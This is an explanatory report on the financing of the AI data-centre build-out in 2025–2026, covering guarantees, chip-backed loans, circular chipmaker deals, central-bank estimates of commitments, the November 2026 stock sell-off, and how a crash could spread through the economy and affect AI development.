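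Few investors would lend until 2049 against a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than an agreed sum, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap. Accounting rules require a company to record such a guarantee as a liability only when it will probably have to pay, and Meta says in its filings that payment is "not probable".

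Suppose Meta left after eight years, when the agreed sum was $20 billion and the best offer for the campus was $8 billion (both numbers are invented). Meta would owe the $12 billion difference. Blue Owl's investors would take any loss beyond the cap on Meta's payment, and the bondholders would lose money only after them. Meta therefore keeps most of the risk of weak AI demand. Because the bondholders depend mainly on Meta's ability to pay, a rating one step below Meta's own is fairly easy to defend.

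Hyperion's bonds yielded roughly a percentage point more than the long-term bonds Meta sold in its own name the same month, an extra cost of about $270 million a year on $27 billion. In return, Meta got the right to leave early and shows less debt on its balance sheet.

Hyperion's bonds are among the safer debt in this market. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found that the riskier debt of data-centre developers is held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mostly to smaller firms) and other private lenders.

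### Loans secured on chips

CoreWeave borrows to buy Nvidia's chips, rents them to AI developers and pledges the chips and the rental contracts to its lenders. If a large customer stops paying, the lenders can seize the chips, but they would probably have to sell them when demand was low.

Lenders allow for this by lending less than the contracts are worth. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites two CoreWeave loan documents that cap lending at 90% of the value of a contract with an investment-grade customer and at 75% for any other customer, a group that includes the leading AI developers. CoreWeave has to find the rest elsewhere. Nvidia could close the gap by cutting its prices. It keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so a 10% discount would use up 13% of that margin and a 25% discount a third of it. Construction could therefore continue for some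 time after lenders became nervous, at the expense of Nvidia's profits.

Lenders are already nervous about CoreWeave's unsecured debt. In mid-October 2026 its notes due in 2031 traded at a yield of 15.21%, about ten percentage points above government bonds, a gap at which traders start to call a bond distressed. That week Nvidia's chief executive said CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling. CoreWeave's filings contradict this. They show that since the spring it had gone back for more of two types of borrowing, and had paid more the second time for both.

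Chipmakers also support this lending. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's report, they often guarantee the resale value of the chips that borrowers pledge as collateral. These guarantees cost chipmakers most when used chips are cheap, which is also when chipmakers are likely to be selling fewer new ones.

### Circular financing

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends all the money on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7 billion of profit, because buying shares counts as an investment, not an expense. The sales returned the $10 billion it had invested but brought in no money from outside the two companies, so its cash has fallen by the $3 billion it spent making the chips.

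The sale may still be sound business. If the developer uses the chips to win paying customers, outside demand will have followed the sale, and the chipmaker's stake may gain value. If the developer fails, the chipmaker writes off its $10 billion stake, though its cash loss is the $3 billion the chips cost to make. The chipmaker's own shareholders could lose far more. At 25 times earnings, $7 billion of profit supports $175 billion of share value, and that profit will not recur unless somebody pays for another round of chips.

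The largest deals follow this pattern only in part, and several have changed since the companies announced them.

In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The plan never became a binding contract, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead. In August it guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus that SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia must pay if OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses a payment and doesn't make it up, and the guarantee shrinks over 20 years. Nvidia's maximum exposure to OpenAI is therefore larger than under the original plan, although it has spent much less cash.

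In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy enough chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, to draw six gigawatts of power. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages, as it takes delivery of the chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, so most of the chips have yet to be delivered. AMD has to deduct the value of the shares from its revenue, as it would a discount, so its reported sales look less strong than those of the chipmaker in the example.

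Oracle is borrowing to build data centres for OpenAI, which agreed in 2025 to buy about $300 billion of computing from it over roughly five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026. Oracle must build the data centres and fill them with chips, many of them Nvidia's, before it can supply that computing. IESE Insight lists $18 billion of Oracle borrowing in September 2025, another $30 billion in February 2026, and separate project loans for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. By late 2026 Oracle had taken on much of the debt, but most of OpenAI's payments were still to come.

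Nvidia is CoreWeave's supplier, its shareholder and, if necessary, its customer. In September 2025 it agreed that until 2032 it would buy any computing power CoreWeave couldn't sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. In January 2026 it invested another $2 billion in CoreWeave. By then, OpenAI had promised CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion. Bond yields in October 2026 suggest that investors didn't think this support was enough.

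The companies argue that suppliers have always helped customers to buy. Carmakers lend to drivers, and aircraft makers help airlines to find finance. Nvidia argued in its November 2025 memo that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backs raise most of their money elsewhere. The $30 billion of OpenAI shares is still fairly small, at about 6% of a year's sales at Nvidia's latest rate, but the Ohio guarantee comes to about 23%, which is hard to describe as small. In 2000 Lucent's promises to finance its customers reached about $8 billion, or roughly a quarter of its sales. Nvidia is in a safer position than Lucent was, because it pays only if its tenant defaults, whereas Lucent had committed itself to lend.

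The ECB's objection to circular deals would stand even if every deal were prudent. Lichtenberg reports that, in the ECB's account, these deals raise the expected revenue of both the chipmaker and the cloud company, because reported demand for a firm's products depends partly on its own decisions to lend or invest. An outsider who sees $10 billion of chip sales can't tell how much customers would have bought with their own money. AI developers' revenue from users is a better measure of demand. It was growing fast, but it is still far smaller than the spending on chips.

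In the week to 20 November 2026 Nvidia's shares fell about 14%, partly on news that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, was examining its accounts. Investors were anxious about those accounts, but the news is not evidence that circular deals had distorted them. An examination isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026) mentions only Nvidia's "accounting treatment", which could mean sales to customers that Nvidia has funded, the value of its stakes, its guarantees or something else.

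### Three official totals

In November 2026 three central banks each published a total for what the companies have promised to pay.

| | Federal Reserve | ECB | Bank of England |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | over $3 trillion | over $4 trillion | over $4 trillion |
| Companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | the same seven and Anthropic | hyperscalers |
| Includes ordinary debt | no | no | yes |

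Anthropic's commitments, which it reported as $895.4 billion in November, probably explain most of the gap between the Fed's and the ECB's figures, although the ECB's data stop in June and its method differs from the Fed's. The Bank of England reaches a similar total using a different method. Michael Barr of the Fed expects the seven companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, and adding that to the Fed's $3 trillion gives nearly $4 trillion.

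Including Anthropic also counts some computing twice. Anthropic promises to pay a cloud company, which promises to pay a developer or a chipmaker for the equipment that will do the computing. Both promises are real, but money from Anthropic's customers would pay for both.

The totals are also larger than what a lender would count as debt. The Fed adds up future payments at face value, so a promise to pay $5 billion a year for 20 years counts as $100 billion. At 5% interest, that promise is worth about $62 billion today. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from company filings and found $1.93 trillion in orders placed with suppliers, $1.14 trillion in leases that hadn't begun, and $115 billion in guarantees for other companies. Guarantees were about 4% of the total, or 7% with Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came too late for the June figures. Some of the contracts have little to do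 with data centres. Alphabet's $707 billion, for example, includes payments for content.

Most of the $3 trillion is money that seven companies, most of them very profitable, have agreed to spend on their own operations. That makes the total less alarming than it sounds, but many of these contracts oblige the buyer to pay even if it no longer wants the goods. A hyperscaler that lost confidence in AI could quickly cancel its plans for next year, but it would still be paying for the contracts it had already signed long afterwards.

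### The ECB's comparison with 2008

*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a study by six ECB staff, compares AI financing with the years before the 2008 crisis. According to Lichtenberg's summary, the study lists five similarities: debt-like promises that companies don't book as debt, revenue that flows back to whoever funded it, credit ratings that bond investors may not believe, loans that last longer than the assets they paid for, and borrowing that builds up outside banks.

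The off-balance-sheet promises are the closest parallel to 2008. Citigroup kept assets in vehicles off its balance sheet, and in December 2007 it had to take $49 billion of them back. Meta could likewise have to record its guarantee as a debt if AI earnings disappointed. But Citigroup's vehicles relied heavily on short-term borrowing, so their lenders could withdraw their money within weeks, while Hyperion's bondholders can't demand early repayment. The ECB expects the debt to reach the companies' balance sheets gradually.

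The telecom boom, which the banks survived, is a better precedent for AI's circular revenue than the 2008 financial crisis, which had little to do with revenue of this kind. The AI boom differs from the telecom boom in that Alphabet and Amazon count the gains as income when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value. Part of the profit that makes their shares look reasonably priced therefore depends on Anthropic's valuation.

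Credit ratings so far give little support to the comparison with 2008. Rating agencies gave their top grade to mortgage securities whose borrowers couldn't repay, and later downgraded 83% of those that Moody's had rated AAA in 2006. Hyperscalers are often rated AA− or higher and have enormous profits to support those ratings. The ECB worries that the ratings are based on expected revenue growth that may not happen. Investors have asked for higher yields on hyperscalers' bonds, but that may simply be because so many have been issued. CoreWeave is a more likely source of a 2008-style surprise, although its yields show that investors already recognise the risk.

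Before the 2008 crisis, banks and their investment vehicles funded long mortgages with short-term loans, so they could run out of cash even while homeowners were still paying. Data centres may have the opposite mismatch, because an owner may owe money for decades on equipment that is obsolete in five years. That can't cause a sudden run, but it can leave a lender with worthless collateral. Hyperion avoids most of this risk because the venture owns the buildings and power systems, while Meta supplies the chips.

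Slok (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that today's non-bank lenders make the financial system safer. Pension funds and insurers have obligations that fall due over decades, so they don't need to sell in a panic, and a data centre with a useful life of 20 years suits them better than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight. This is the best reply to the comparison with the 2008 financial crisis, although Apollo is itself a large private lender and would like more of this business. The 20-year life is also much more accurate for the building than for the chips, which make up most of the cost.

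Some of the lenders have less stable funding than pension funds. Business development companies, which hold some of the riskier data-centre debt, were still limiting withdrawals in autumn 2026 as investors took out more than they put in, according to 樊's summary of the Fed's report.

The ECB warned that a boom built on credit could leave too much capacity and losses for lenders even if AI transformed the economy, according to *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (2026), an account of the ECB's review by the Chinese newswire 财联社. The Fed puts outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. That is close to the total for American subprime mortgages in early 2007, about $1.3 trillion, though heavily indebted institutions held many of those mortgages.

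## How a fall in AI assets could spread

A fall in AI asset prices could hurt people who don't own these assets. Households that feel poorer would spend less, companies would cancel investment, lenders would lose money on data-centre debt, and indebted funds would sell other assets to repay their loans. Lower spending and investment would slow the economy, and lenders' losses and forced selling could damage the financial system.

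### Household wealth and spending

*Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, estimates that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. The estimate is based on a comparison of American counties. When share prices rose, jobs and pay, especially at businesses that sell to local people, grew more in counties where residents owned more shares. The same estimate gives a rough idea of how much people cut back when prices fall.

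On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, lost $2.5 trillion of its value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). American households bore only part of that, since foreigners own nearly a fifth of American shares. If households' part was 70% (an assumption) and the loss lasted, their spending would fall by

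$2.5 trillion × 0.70 × 0.032 ≈ $56 billion a year

That is less than 0.2% of an economy of about $32 trillion, so even a steep one-day fall in stock prices does little by itself to reduce spending.

A crash on the scale of the dot-com crash would be far worse. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, formerly second-in-command at the IMF, estimated in *The Economist* that it would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. If households cut annual spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, the American loss would reduce spending by $640 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. Gopinath also estimated that GDP growth would fall by about two percentage points, before counting any drop in investment. That could easily cause a recession. But these estimates assume that the whole stock market falls as it did after 2000, not only AI shares.

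In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a moderate correction in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would lower global growth that year by about 0.4 percentage points from its forecast of 3.3%.

All these estimates are uncertain because share ownership is so concentrated. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares. They can afford to keep spending after a loss, but they also account for a large part of all spending, so sales at shops and restaurants would fall noticeably if they did cut back.

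### Cancelled investment, and how much growth depends on AI

News reports often credit AI with most of America's growth. Associated Press' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes the AI build-out as "driving much of the U.S. economy's growth". A popular source for this idea is a calculation the Harvard economist Jason Furman published in September 2025. He found that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP, but its increase equaled 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year.

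The arithmetic was correct, but people drew the wrong conclusion from it, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If an American company buys a $100 server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, so American GDP doesn't change. The 92% figure included spending on such servers as investment without subtracting the imports. Furman also pointed out at the time that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more.

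Furman's later estimate, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (9 November 2026), allows for imports and puts the gain from building data centres at about 0.3% of GDP so far, or roughly $95 billion. Adding the extra spending that came from the stock market boom brings it to about 0.6%. That is useful growth, but much less than the size of the boom would suggest.

If a hyperscaler loses confidence in AI, it first drops projects that it hasn't contracted for. Orders for chips and memory fall, and Taiwan and South Korea bear much of the loss. In the United States, electricians, builders, and the makers of turbines and transformers lose work. They then spend less, which Furman's 0.3% may not fully capture. Even so, the cancelled construction alone would probably slow American growth without causing a recession. Torsten Slok of Apollo noted in August that the housing boom peaked at 6.6% of GDP, more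 than double what the data-centre build-out has reached so far (The Star, *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, 2026). Houses also need much more local labour per dollar than racks of imported chips.

The Fed might have less room to cut interest rates than it did after the dot-com crash, when it lowered its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. Energy prices have pushed up inflation, and the ECB reports that major central banks were raising rates in autumn 2026. Central banks could still cut rates in a slump, but with a greater risk of worsening inflation.

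### Who would absorb losses on the debt

Suppose an AI developer stops paying for its data centre. The company that owns the building misses an interest payment, and its lenders have to revalue the loan. If the lender is a private credit fund, its own investors may ask for their money back. The fund then limits withdrawals and makes fewer new loans, including to companies that have nothing to do with AI. According to 樊's summary of the Fed's report, business development companies were already under this sort of pressure, and their share prices had fallen.

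The Fed found that the largest American banks had "close to $1 trillion of exposure". *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that this figure covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, AI-related special purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. A loan to Microsoft therefore counts in the same way as a loan to a developer with one tenant. The banks would lose the full amount only if every borrower failed and had nothing left to seize.

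According to older and narrower data from the Chicago Fed, one of the Fed's regional banks, large banks had promised about $450 billion in business loans to AI-related industries in late 2025, and borrowers had drawn $150 billion of that. Worried companies tend to draw on their credit lines while they still can, as many did in March 2020. In a crisis, banks could therefore end up lending more of the remaining $300 billion just as these borrowers became riskier.

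Large banks could probably cope with direct losses. A loss of a tenth of their roughly $1 trillion in AI exposure would be $100 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks lost about $550 billion in a hypothetical severe recession and still had more than the minimum required capital. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) notes that these annual tests cover the banks' AI exposures too. But an AI crash might bring a recession, and the banks would then face losses on ordinary loans at the same time. They also have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, which grow when long-term interest rates rise.

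John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August that he was "not as worried" about borrowing for AI because companies with high earnings were managing it. That fairly describes Alphabet, but not CoreWeave or a developer with no other business.

Euro area banks have little direct exposure to AI assets, but the ECB describes their links with non-banks as strong. Banks lend to hedge funds, take deposits from investment funds and trade derivatives with insurers, so a bank that owns no AI debt can still lose money when one of these firms does. Lagarde (2026) expects trouble to reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices and market contagion, because euro area investors hold little AI debt for now.

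The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes protecting pension funds by barring them from buying speculative securities linked to data centres, and possibly making them sell those they already own. A ban on new purchases would limit pensioners' losses, but forcing sales would be risky if prices were already falling, and it would remove some of the lenders best able to wait for a recovery.

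### Forced selling

A fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell even if its managers expect prices to recover. Suppose a fund holds $100 of shares, bought with $20 of its own money and $80 of debt, and its lender lets it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If the shares fall 5%, they are worth $95 and the fund's own money shrinks to $15. It can now hold only $75 of shares, so it must sell $20 worth, about a fifth of what it has left. Those sales lower prices for other funds with similar limits.

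A fund that loses money on AI shares may prefer to sell other assets, such as government bonds, because they are easier to sell quickly. A fall in technology shares could therefore disturb markets unconnected to technology. According to 樊, the Fed found that hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since the Fed's records began in 2013, and that a small number of funds had done most of it. Trouble at one of those funds could have a large effect.

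According to Lichtenberg, Michael Barr of the Fed warned that opacity can deepen sell-offs because "it is hard to know where risk resides". A lender who can't tell which funds hold bad data-centre debt has reason to demand more collateral from all of them.

Lagarde reported in her letter of 6 November 2026 that hyperscalers' bond sales have had no significant effect on government bond yields. But investors were buying willingly at the time, so this isn't evidence of how government bonds would behave if hedge funds had to sell them quickly.

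### The sell-off of November 2026

AI shares had been falling on and off since mid-October. They fell again on 4 November, the day after the Democrats swept the midterm elections, although the wider market had its best day in three months. On 5 November the selling spread to the wider market. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025. That put it in a correction, nearly 12% below its record of 6 October. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points, Dow Slides 1,833 Points in Tech Rout* reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% to 7,353 and that all 11 of its sectors closed lower.

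The main reported cause was a fear that newly elected Democrats would hold up data-centre construction. Analysts at the bank UBS thought pauses could threaten about 30% of the American capacity due to open in 2028. Investors also worried about high borrowing costs, and some thought the shares had become too expensive. A fall caused by fear of construction delays is only weak evidence of a bubble. A construction ban would badly hurt chipmakers but could raise the rent that owners of existing data centres charge, whereas a collapse in demand for AI would hurt both groups.

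Investors were harshest on companies that depended on new construction or on borrowing. AMD fell 17% and Nvidia 9%, while Amazon and Alphabet each fell 2.2%. CoreWeave's shares had at least halved in a month. The cost of insuring its debt against default for five years reached a record 12.7% of the insured sum per year, according to The Straits Times. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, which is the usual assumption, that price implies a yearly chance of default of about

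12.7% / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 21%

The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect.

Shares recovered some ground and then fell further. In the week to 20 November, the Nasdaq 100 lost 10.4% and the S&P 500 lost 8.6%. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) attributed the losses on 19 November to worries that the AI boom might be over. The next day the S&P 500 fell another 3.7%, and the Nasdaq Composite was down for the year, as Associated Press' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026) reported. That put it more than 15% below its October record.

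Anthropic went public during the rout. It sold shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the end of the day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total sold to 1.127 billion (Anthropic, 2026), or $93.5 billion at the offer price. Investors were clearly still willing to fund a leading AI company, though one with weaker sales might have had to postpone its offering.

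A later one-day rise of 1.5% left the S&P 500 at about 7,059, still 4% below its close on 5 November. Phillips (2026), in *The Stock Market Just Had Its Worst Week in 19 Months*, found only eight worse weeks in 27 years. After six of them, shares fell at least another 17% at some point in the next year, but after five of the eight they were higher a year later. Eight cases, several from the same crises, are too few to predict what will happen this time.

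The financial system held up well. The Bank of England found only limited spillovers between markets, and the British government bond market kept working normally. The Bank did find signs that hedge funds had sold assets in autumn 2026 to reduce their debts, but its example was French government bonds, where investors were worried about France's politics and public finances. This is not good evidence that AI shares caused the forced selling.

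The sell-off tested whether markets could cope with a fast fall in AI share prices, but not whether they could cope with widespread defaults on data-centre debt. A tenant can keep paying rent after its share price has halved. Defaults come when companies run out of cash or can't refinance their debt, which takes longer. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, for example, but WorldCom didn't file for bankruptcy until July 2002. Lenders to CoreWeave may not know for a year or two whether insurance against its default was priced correctly.

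### Whether the government would step in

If there were large defaults, lenders might hope for government help. At a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company was looking for banks, private equity and perhaps the federal government to help finance its data centres, and spoke of a government "backstop", or guarantee. With a guarantee, lenders would charge less interest and lend a larger share of the cost, but taxpayers would owe the money if OpenAI couldn't pay.

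Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman agreed that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions, and said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for US chip factories. But in late October OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which would subsidise them without leaving the government with a failed company's debts.

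Later that month the Energy Department lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft had agreed to buy the electricity, so public money was supporting the build-out, though the plant would have other potential customers if Microsoft left. Nvidia, rather than the government, provided the guarantee for OpenAI's data centres, promising up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus.

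Sacks's argument works if one developer fails because its rivals are better, but it is less convincing if demand disappoints and all of them run short of money at once. Governments often promise not to rescue companies and then change their minds when the alternative is a banking crisis, so lenders may not entirely believe him. Kevin Warsh said on 16 November 2026 that Fed staff had begun to model several AI scenarios, including one in which AI disappoints.

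### What a crash would do to AI development and safety work

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in *AI stocks could crash* (2024) that a crash would probably delay advanced AI somewhat by making it harder for developers to raise money for computing. His later essay *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) supports this by attributing much of AI's recent progress to rapid growth in computing power and research staff, both of which are expensive. Todd also thought a crash could hurt safety work, because many of its donors own AI shares or similar assets and the public might decide that warnings about powerful AI had been part of the hype. Safety funding is now more closely tied to share prices, because Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and some of that would probably go to safety research. A delay would give safety researchers more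 time, but many of them work for the companies that would be cutting costs.
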